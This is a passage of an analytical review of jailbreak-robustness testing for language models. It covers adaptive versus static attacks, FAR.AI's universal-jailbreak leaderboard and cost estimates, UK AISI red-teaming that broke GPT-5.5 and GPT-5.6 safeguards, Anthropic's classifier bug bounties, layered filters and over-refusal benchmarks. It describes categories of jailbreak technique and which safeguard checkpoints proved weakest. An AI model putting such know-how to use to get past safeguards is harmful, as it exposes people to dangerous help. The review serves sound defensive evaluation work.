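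Static obfuscation succeeded on at most 0.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A benchmark that used only this kind of attack would have made both models look almost perfectly safe, as supporters of adaptive testing would expect. But adaptation added little against Fable 5.1, where a single persuasive rewrite did almost as well as tree search.

Fable 5 left 44% of the attempts unanswered, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the answered attempts, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Its lower overall success rate on Fable 5 therefore came mostly from the model declining to answer. This is still an advantage for Fable 5, because an attacker who gets no answer has failed.

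The study also shows how much an adaptive test can change between versions. The first version covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It used three AI judges, one of which agreed with almost every suspected success and so effectively decided the vote. The revised version added Fable 5.1, used five judges for all three models, and counted a success only if at least four agreed.

This rule affects the ranking. Opus 4.8 would be the most vulnerable model if one or two judges' votes were enough, but Fable 5.1 would be if at least three had to agree. Fable 5 is the least vulnerable either way. A newer attacking model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, so some of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may come from a better attacker. Nobody has rerun the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

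### Can an adaptive test rank models?

Critics of this approach point out that almost every model breaks if the attacker can search for long enough. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of tries against one model and 5% against another. After 500 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is above 99% for both. A test that allows that many tries would give the two models nearly the same score, even though the second is clearly weaker, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

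Nasr and colleagues would probably accept this. They warn that their figures are not comparable across defences, and say they wanted to learn whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. If a developer claims that a defence stops nearly all attacks, one good attack is enough to refute the claim without any ranking of defences. This works for checking a claim, but it doesn't help a company decide which of several imperfect models to buy.

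The buyer would do better to limit the search. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a public tracker that measures how often prompt injection succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica reported rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, so a test with retries can still clearly separate models. It can also separate them on jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the same limited search broke two of four leading models and failed on the other two.

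The ranking may then depend on how many tries the test allows. For example, model A might break on 40% of tries for half of the requests and never for the rest, while model B breaks on 5% of tries for every request. With one try per request, attacks succeed on 20% of requests against A and 5% against B. With 50 tries, A levels off at 50% while B reaches 92%. Both rankings are correct, because A is more vulnerable to a casual attacker and B to a persistent one.

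Rankings of attacks can reverse in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional story. On one open model, the rewriting attack led by 32 points when it was allowed up to 25 responses and the story attack was allowed one. It trailed by 50 points when each was allowed five. They had also let the rewriting attack run fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

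Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving competing attacks the same number of responses and reporting how failures accumulate as the attacker keeps trying. For example, a tester could publish success rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries and let readers pick the one that matches the attacker they worry about. This is less convenient than a single score, but the tester doesn't have to choose one number of tries for all readers.

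### Cost and repeatability

Adaptive tests are also expensive. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short piece of adversarial text. Large-scale human testing is expensive too, and testers vary widely in skill. In the study of Claude models, the testers gave up on running PAIR against Fable 5.1 because of the cost, and a bug stopped their PAIR run against Fable 5 about halfway through.

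Testers can save some computation. In the tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, slightly more than half of the successes came at the first step, so even a short search finds many weaknesses. The searches had at most three steps, so these results don't show how many more a much longer search would find. For attacks that only retry, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how widely success probabilities vary between requests and use that to forecast the results of a longer run. In their tests on synthetic data, this matched the usual method's accuracy with between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computation.

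Repeating an adaptive test is a harder problem, because two runs will produce different prompts, and a human competition can't be rerun with the same people knowing as little as they did the first time. Supporters can reply that a second team needs to repeat the procedure, not the prompts. To make that possible, the first team has to publish which attacker it used, what feedback the attacker received, how many tries the attacker had and when it stopped. Several runs would also show how much the result varies by chance. Hughes and colleagues estimated this with little extra work by resampling their recorded attempts to simulate 100 runs.

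Other researchers can also check individual jailbreaks by resubmitting the successful prompt, but one attempt is not enough. Hughes and colleagues found that prompts that had worked once produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when reused. At that rate, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful answer about 90% of the time. On a live product, a check may also fail because the provider has since fixed the problem.

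The result also depends on how hard the tester tried. A provider testing its own model has a reason to stop early, and a tester who finds no successful attack may only have searched poorly. Nasr and colleagues concede that no experiment can prove a defence robust, only show that attempts to break it failed. They recommend that AI companies give human testers the details of their defences, and that academic researchers publish their code so that others can attack it. Fixing the budget before the test starts would also help, because the tester could not stop as soon as the score looked good.

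Because of these costs, it makes sense to keep fixed prompt sets as a first check. A developer can run one cheaply after every update, and failing it is enough to show that a model has a weakness. Only models that pass need the more expensive adaptive test.

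## The case for measuring what a jailbreak costs to find

When an adaptive test breaks every model, the tester can still compare them by recording how long each break took. One model may take ten minutes to break and another a week. Supporters of this measure think the difference matters more than a success rate, because an attacker with limited time and money may give up on the second model. OpenAI takes a similar view in its account of GPT-5.6, where it accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it wants finding one to take considerable time and effort.

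Universal jailbreaks matter most here because an attacker only has to find one once. If the search costs F and each later use costs u, then n answers cost

$$F + nu$$

If a reusable attack costs $300 to find and 10 cents per use, a single answer costs about $300, but a thousand answers cost 40 cents each. Someone with one dangerous question might do better with an attack tailored to it, while someone who needs help with every stage of a long project has much more reason to look for a reusable one. A provider that raises the search cost, F, therefore makes such projects more expensive.

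You can't infer F from a success rate. If a published attack works on 2% of requests, finding one that works on nearly all of them might take another hour or another year.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard that estimates this search cost for leading closed models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities, and adapted most of them because providers block prompts that circulate widely.

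Of the 67 techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. Another 21 strengthen an attack, for example by claiming false authority. A further 17 change the form of the content, by encoding the text or turning it into an image, for example, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages sent after the model answers. Each attack uses one of the 23 techniques that can carry a request and any mix of the strengthening techniques, with at most one change of form and one follow-up.

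This gives more than 10⁸ possible attacks, far too many to run. The team drew 1,000 of them at random by computer and asked one experienced red-teamer to build another 500. Both sets were spread roughly evenly across the 23 carriers, so the expert could not use one favourite carrier for all 500 attacks.

The 360 test requests cover five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Half ask for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half and agreed less about the chemical and explosives requests than about the others.

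Some earlier benchmarks included questions that were fine for a model to answer. To check their own requests for this problem, Timm and colleagues put each one to the models ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so on one request and Grok 4.5 on 15, so the jailbreaks did have refusals to overcome.

Running all 1,500 attacks on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. The team instead filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

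1. The attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 54 of the domain's full 72 requests, which is 75%.

An attack that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage took 240,000 attempts. It probably discarded few good attacks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of succeeding on fewer than four out of eight.

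### Two models broke and two held

The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain and the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert attacks (of 500) | Cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

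Random search found a universal jailbreak about once every 16 attacks on Grok and once every 56 on Gemini. By comparison, 77% of the expert's hand-built attacks worked on Grok and 46% worked on Gemini. Someone with that much experience might need only one or two tries, so the dollar figures apply to an attacker who has the tools but doesn't know which techniques work. The true number of successful attacks is probably higher, because the automated judge missed about a quarter of them.

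The expert attacks were also more likely to work in several domains, but they mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already found. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the average success rates of the expert and random-search attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search may be enough to show where a model is weak, although ten combinations from two models are not much evidence.

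A single price for each model hides large differences between domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in every other domain. Its developer seems to have fixed the weaknesses in biology but not those in the other domains.

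According to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support that, since $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also used these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets actionable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use.

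If a model fails this standard, someone can break it reliably with widely known techniques, but a model that passes may still have jailbreaks that this search didn't find. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail. The search found no universal jailbreaks for the two strongest models or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Random sampling also avoids some of the ageing that affects fixed benchmarks, because FAR.AI can draw a new set of a thousand attacks from the same 10⁸ combinations. A developer that trained against all 67 techniques would still score better without necessarily being safer against a new technique. That seems acceptable for a minimum standard, since the standard requires resistance to known techniques.

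### What follows from finding nothing

It may seem odd to put a price on jailbreaks that nobody found. But a long search without success is still evidence that successes are rare. If each random attack has a probability p of being universal, the probability that all 1,000 fail is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

At p = 0.3%, the chance that the search would find no universal jailbreak is about 5%. At any higher rate, it would have found at least one more than 95% of the time. So with 95% confidence, the rate is below about 0.3%, and an attacker would need more than 330 random attacks on average to find one.

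Appendix B of the technical report gets the same number by dividing the number of attacks by the number of successes. When there are no successes, it divides by −ln(0.05), which is about 3, so 1,000 attacks with no successes give about 333. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after N attempts with no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/N.

The rule works even if many of the attacks resemble one another, because a computer drew each one at random. It doesn't work for the 500 expert attacks, because a person chose them. It also covers only attacks that the toolkit can build, and a rate just under 0.3% would still mean nearly 300,000 working jailbreaks among the toolkit's 10⁸ combinations.

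This lower bound also depends on how long the tester searched. If FAR.AI had drawn 10,000 attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have been ten times higher for the same models. The "over $14,200" figure therefore partly reflects FAR.AI's budget, and the tie between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is not evidence that they are equally strong.

### Turning attacks into dollars

The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages of the money spent on random search per universal jailbreak found. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tries attacks one at a time and stops at the first that works. In simplified notation, their formula is

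$$\text{cost} = c \times m \times \frac{N}{W} \times r$$

Here c is the price of one request, m the average number of requests spent on each attack, N the number of attacks in the pool, W the number of successes among them, and r a correction for near-duplicates.

The imagined attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. An attack that passes is tested on 103 requests, including the first eight, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. If one attack in ten passes the first test, m is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5. Doubtful successes count only partly towards W, so an attack measured at exactly 75% adds about a third of a success.

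The correction for near-duplicates is more debatable. The overlap between two attacks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that all attacks use. Suppose there are ten equally good successes and every pair has an overlap of 0.6. The formula counts them as about 1.6 distinct successes and multiplies the cost by 6.4. But someone drawing at random from the same pool would take just as long to find one of the ten if they were all different. Similarity matters more once the provider responds, because blocking one technique might disable all ten.

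By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 to find on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain, with biology excluded.

The $14,200 bound is harder to reconstruct. For chemical requests to Grok, dropping bad attacks early cuts the estimated cost from $719 to $102. Early dropping should help even more against Claude Fable 5, where no attack proved universal, yet the bound there is $14,200 with or without it. The bound is also the same for all four models wherever the search found nothing, although their providers charge different prices.

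The bound therefore seems to assume that an attacker runs the full test on nearly every attack. At 103 requests each, 334 attacks take about 34,400 requests, so $14,200 is 41 cents per request. An attacker who dropped each failure after eight requests would need about 2,700 requests, costing around $1,100 at the same price. That is still higher than any of the estimates for Grok or Gemini, so the ranking would not change. But the gap with Grok's $102 for chemical requests would shrink from about 139-fold to 11-fold. The claim of "over a hundredfold" looks much less secure than the claim that two models were broken and two resisted.

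Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula and found that the ranking of the models never changed, but the dollar amounts changed a lot. Gemini's median across domains ranged from $285 to $3,300 depending only on how many requests the attacker used to screen each attack. The estimated cost also fell when they raised the success rate an attack needs to count as universal, even though a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. This happens because a stricter threshold takes fewer requests to confirm. The estimates are reasonable for ranking models, but not for determining what a jailbreak would actually cost to find.

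### Limits of the search

Timm and colleagues used only static attacks in their search because running adaptive ones at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so leaving them out matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Every test was also a plain chat, with a request and sometimes a scripted follow-up. None of the models used tools or worked through a long task as an agent. This may not matter much for chemistry, where an attacker would mostly want a written answer. It matters more for hacking, because the model can carry out the work itself, and defences that block harmful text may miss an attack split into innocent-looking steps.

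The cost estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so the formula leaves out the work of building it. According to the launch post, someone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching online. Building software that combines them, runs thousands of attempts and recognises a good answer would take much longer.

It also leaves out account bans and the provider's later fixes. Suppose a $300 jailbreak lasts three days before the provider blocks it. An attacker who needs a month of help would have to find about ten, for a total of $3,000, and the later ones may be harder to find. A provider that responds quickly can make its model more expensive to misuse without changing the leaderboard price.

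### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has jailbroken both of the OpenAI models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

The Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert red-teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that it worked on every malicious cyber request. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own external testers confirmed the fix, but the Institute could not verify the final version. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29 and found nothing.

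The Institute (AISI) then tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. OpenAI reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model complete long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model seemed to lose none of its hacking ability. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak by launch on July 9, but the Institute expects that more testing would find similar ones. OpenAI's account is the main one, since AISI's list of red-team posts had no separate account of this test by late November 2026.

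FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after launch and found no universal jailbreak. This is consistent with the Institute's result, because the two groups used very different attackers. The Institute's experts could adapt their attacks and see information that no customer can: the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live labels from the classifiers. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and used the ordinary API.

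The targets differed too, because the Institute worked on versions that OpenAI was still repairing and FAR.AI tested the repaired one. The Institute's jailbreaks also covered long agentic tasks, which FAR.AI didn't test. Both results fit a model that resists known techniques well but can be jailbroken by skilled people who can see how its defences respond.

Neither test covers what may be the most worrying attacker, a skilled person who adapts to the launched product with only a customer's access. The Institute had extra access, so it probably needed fewer hours than that person would, but finding out how many fewer would require rerunning the test under ordinary conditions. FAR.AI's bound doesn't cover this attacker because it applies only to random draws from a fixed collection.

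OpenAI's searches suggest that spending more money doesn't necessarily find more. Using the best universal jailbreak from 700,000 GPU hours of automated search, OpenAI's model solved 83% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, when OpenAI turned blocking off. It solved 10% with an early version of the safeguards on, and none after further fixes. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU hour, that search would have cost $700,000. The Institute's experts found jailbreaks within hours that got past the safeguards, although they had help that an automated search may not have had.

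### Expert hours as a measure of cost

The Institute's results point to a different measure of effort, the number of hours that skilled people need. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works at the Institute, used this measure to compare systems. Davies reported that every leading model the Institute had tested was still vulnerable, but that the time needed to break one varied enormously. Over six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, a 42-fold increase that a verdict of "broken" would have missed.

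Measuring the hours needed to find a jailbreak also helps show where a provider has put its effort. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. He attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. FAR.AI's random search also did worst on biology, even against the two weakest models it tested.

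The main advantage of expert hours is that they include adaptation, which FAR.AI's dollar estimate leaves out. They can also make a jailbreak look much cheaper. At an assumed $200 an hour, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's bound for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, $1,200 wouldn't necessarily buy a criminal a universal jailbreak, because few people have the skill to find one and most of them wouldn't sell it to a criminal.

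The time taken by a single search is also a very imprecise estimate of the average. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If one search succeeds after six hours, the true average could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 237 hours at 95% confidence. Timing several independent teams would narrow this range considerably, but there are few such teams and their time is expensive.

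Under the same assumption, testers can also learn from failed searches. If a team works for 30 hours without success, the average time to find a jailbreak is probably above 10 hours, by the rule of three that also applies to FAR.AI's random draws. Published accounts usually report how long a successful search took, and they would be more useful if they also reported the hours spent on failed searches.

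Experts also improve with practice. OpenAI values outside testers who have worked on several of its launches because they don't have to start from scratch with each model. If such a team breaks a new model faster than the old one, the safeguards may be weaker or the team may have learned more. If the team takes longer, the result is easier to interpret, because the safeguards must have improved faster than the attackers. The increase Davies reports, from ten minutes to seven hours, is encouraging for this reason, provided the testers had similar access each time.

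The hours needed to find a jailbreak can be compared between models only if testers report their access, their tools and their experience with earlier versions. They should also say whether "six hours" means one person's time or a team's combined time, and what success rate they required before calling an attack universal. OpenAI reported "within hours" but, of these details, gave only the testers' access.

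### Newer models

Timm and colleagues plan to update the leaderboard with each major release. Their July results cover seven models and predate Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI put into ChatGPT on August 6. The system card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes the same set of safeguards as in July. But the July result for Sol may not carry over, because the model changed and OpenAI has to tune some of its classifiers separately for each model. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, kept using the July version.

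The security company F5 has scored some models that FAR.AI did not test. Its August ranking, in F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*, uses a security score instead of a cost. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.0 and Grok 4.5 came last with 45.2, down from 70.3 for Grok 4.3. These results broadly agree with FAR.AI's. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.6 and 97.4. A buyer can't tell from such small differences near the top of the scale whether breaking Fable 5 would take an attacker an extra minute or an extra month.

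## Should the test include the provider's filters?

OpenAI's published jailbreak scores are for its models without their production filters, and Cisco also tested models without the filters a finished product might add. FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.6 with its safeguards in place. Differences between these results therefore reflect both the models and the safeguards active during each test.

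People test the model alone to learn what its training achieved. If a new version refuses more jailbreaks and nothing else has changed, the improvement came from training. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also repeat the test years later. The result still applies where the filters don't, such as when a software fault disables one or when approved partners use Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted.

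People who test the whole system want to know what a user can get from it. If a jailbreak makes the model write dangerous instructions but the output filter blocks them, the attacker has gained nothing, yet a model-only test would still count the attack as a success. For a closed product, the whole-system result seems the better main figure to report, because an ordinary attacker can't remove the filters. But it is harder to repeat and explain.

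### Adding filters to a model-only test

Xin and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They ran ten published attacks on seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and then put the prompts and answers through six filters. The table shows five of the attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. The pass rate is the share of exchanges in which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. Llama Guard is a safety classifier from Meta, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers asked to spot harmful text.

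| Attack | ASR, model alone | Pass rate, OpenAI moderation API | Pass rate, Llama Guard | Pass rate, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 66% | 38% | 21% | 1% |
| CodeChameleon | 54% | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| Crescendo | 32% | 22% | 4% | 1% |
| DrAttack | 12% | 43% | 19% | 2% |

It is tempting to read the pass rate as the success rate with the filter on, but it also counts exchanges in which the attack failed. DrAttack's pass rate with OpenAI's filter is 43%, although the attack only worked 12% of the time. A real success has to pass the filter and also contain a harmful answer. If A is the success rate on the model alone and P is the pass rate, the success rate for the whole system lies between these limits:

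$$\max(0,\,A+P-1)\ \le\ \text{ASR}_{\text{system}}\ \le\ \min(A,\,P)$$

So the success rate of random search did fall from 97% to about zero. TAP's fell from 66% to at most 21% with Llama Guard. DrAttack's success rate with OpenAI's filter could be anywhere from 0% to 12%, so the filter may have stopped anywhere from all to none of the successful attacks. A few of the published figures can't be right. For another attack on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard reportedly stopped 92% of the prompts at the input but passed 21% of the exchanges.

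Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, but this claim is weakened because one of the six, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless prompt they gave it. The result for o3 is better evidence. The model flagged 99% of plain harmful requests and 14% of harmless ones on the same topics, at about one cent per exchange.

The study tested add-on filters, so it doesn't show how well the providers' complete systems work. Most of the attacks also weren't designed to beat a filter, so these pass rates are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve. Still, the study is good evidence that an attack's high success rate on a bare model may be a poor guide to its success rate on a filtered one.

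### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Anthropic's filters together with the model they protect. Anthropic starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and Anthropic uses them to train one classifier to check inputs and another to check the protected model's outputs as it writes them. The version of the filters that outsiders attacked covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a test made up of questions about fraud would mostly measure the model's own refusals.

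The company ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. About 183 people actively competed for up to $15,000. To win the full amount, a participant needed a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nobody managed this in an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

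Willison was disappointed with this criterion because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also show concerning gaps. He has a point, since nine of the 113 reports answered more than six questions at half the detail, although Sharma and colleagues think the best ones mainly exploited the grading.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. On automated tests about chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the bounty hunters had attacked only the prototype, so the most impressive security result doesn't come from the version with the acceptable refusal rate.

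Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model for a week. According to its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had it easier than a real attacker because a grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. A test with frozen filters does not measure the provider's ability to respond to attacks.

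*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which first checks every exchange with a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal signals and needs very little compute. The probe sends the most suspicious traffic, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. An attack counts as a serious break if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

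| Design | Serious breaks | Attack queries | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

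Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. It also had the lowest rate of serious breaks, but that rate is based on a single break in 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12% if breaks occur independently. At the third design's rate, the chance would be almost 50%. So the data don't show that the final design is more robust than the third. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools. The designs are also hard to compare because they guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests.

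The reduction in compute is much clearer. Anthropic puts the new system's extra compute at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where the newer implementation of the first design refused only 0.073% of traffic, making the drop about a third. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two designs immediately before it.

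### Working out which layer stopped a request

Suppose the input filter stops a share a of attacks, the model refuses a share b of the rest, and the output filter stops a share c of what remains. The system as a whole stops

$$1-(1-a)(1-b)(1-c)$$

A system that stops 99% of attacks might have one layer that stops 99% and two that stop nothing, or three layers that each stop about 78%. An outside tester would get the same result for both. But the first system stops nothing if its one working layer fails, while the second still stops about 95% after losing any one layer.

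During the bug bounty on the prototype, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error, which is a good reason to test the assembled product even when every part has done well separately.

A provider can measure how much each layer of protection contributes by switching layers off. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty prompts on four versions of their system. The success rate was 16% on a model with no safety training, 14% with training, 2% with training and the input classifier, and 0.5% with training and both classifiers. Participants had written these prompts to beat the classifiers, and many had changed the question so much that even the unprotected model gave no useful answer.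 The small drop from training is therefore not a fair measure of its value, because attacks aimed at one layer don't fairly test another.

Outside testers can't switch off a provider's filters, and they may not be testing the same product their readers use, because an app and an API can have different filters, default settings and responses to a block. For *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 popular chatbot products through their websites in 2024. They worked by hand because a web interface makes automated testing difficult. They had expected the products to add strong protection beyond the models' own training, but all 17 were vulnerable to some kind of jailbreak. They didn't name the products, so readers can't check which have improved.

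Filters can also change during a test. A tester could detect some changes by running the same small set of prompts at the start and end. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier and later results probably come from different systems.

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tried to locate safeguard failures from the outside. They divided safeguards into four checkpoints, two on the input and two on the output. In each pair, one checks literal wording and the other checks intent. They designed 13 types of prompt, each aimed at one checkpoint, and sent 3,312 test cases to three models through their APIs. The table shows how often the models complied fully.

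| Target of the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 2% | 2% | 11% |
| Input wording | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| Input intent | 7% | 3% | 33% |
| Output wording | 61% | 24% | 34% |
| Output intent | 47% | 39% | 33% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that output checks are the weakest. However, the prompts aimed at output checks also contained framing meant to pass the input-intent check, so their success rates reflect both techniques. On Gemini, the additional output techniques made almost no difference. The AI judge received only the category of harm, not the original request, so it couldn't check whether an answer delivered what the request had asked for. Some prompts may have succeeded by turning the request into a more acceptable question.

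They also call their four-part pipeline "a useful abstraction" and don't claim that the companies built their systems this way. The results show that the models are vulnerable to different kinds of prompt, but are much weaker evidence about which safeguard failed or whether a separate output check existed.

### Defences that depend on their assumptions

A tester who can't see the provider's filters might add a published defence to an open model and test that instead. The result depends heavily on whether the attacks fit the defence's assumptions. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) checked this for six defences that act on the input, using six open models and jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent language.

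One of the defences, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and takes a majority vote on the results. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only for attacks that stop working when a few characters change. Many machine-generated strings of gibberish do, and SmoothLLM's inventors reported success rates below 1% for one such attack. The guarantee doesn't apply to a fluent request, which still means the same thing with a few typos in it. Perplexity filters, which look for unusual wording, have a similar limitation. The one in this study flagged none of 3,000 records because their wording was ordinary.

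Attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average without any defence, and between 10.7% and 16.0% of the time with one of the five defences against single prompts. Four of the six models had refused all the single prompts without a defence, so nearly all the successes came from the other two. In these tests, choosing a better model helped far more than adding a defence.

Pratap and colleagues also report, less convincingly, that defences made models less safe in 11 of 30 combinations. Five of the 11 involve defences that, as described, can only block requests, which can't make a model comply more often. Those increases, which reach 11 percentage points, presumably come from random variation between runs or errors by the judge. The largest increase in the study, from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, is not much bigger.

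The sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations, raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations where the jailbreak succeeded and in 15% of the others. Its developers had reported a 93% success rate on a benchmark where the individual steps looked more suspicious. A tester who writes only "with a conversation monitor" therefore tells the reader very little.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

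A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A filter that blocks half of all requests at random would halve any attack success rate, even though it can't recognise attacks. So a lower success rate is an improvement only if the system still answers harmless requests.

By this standard, Anthropic's prototype classifiers could clearly distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic, although they were set to block far too much. Refusing 44% of requests at random would have lowered the success rate in the replayed bounty prompts from 14% to about 8%. The prototype lowered it to 0.5%.

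Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, built *Fortress*, a benchmark that measures both kinds of error. It has about 1,010 expert-written harmful prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, 500 of them public. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of that crime.

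For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response gives usable help. Three AI judges answer the questions, and the risk score is the average percentage that at least two judges answer with yes. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The table shows six models from 2024 and 2025, and lower is better in both columns.

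| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with thinking | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini | 30.1 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

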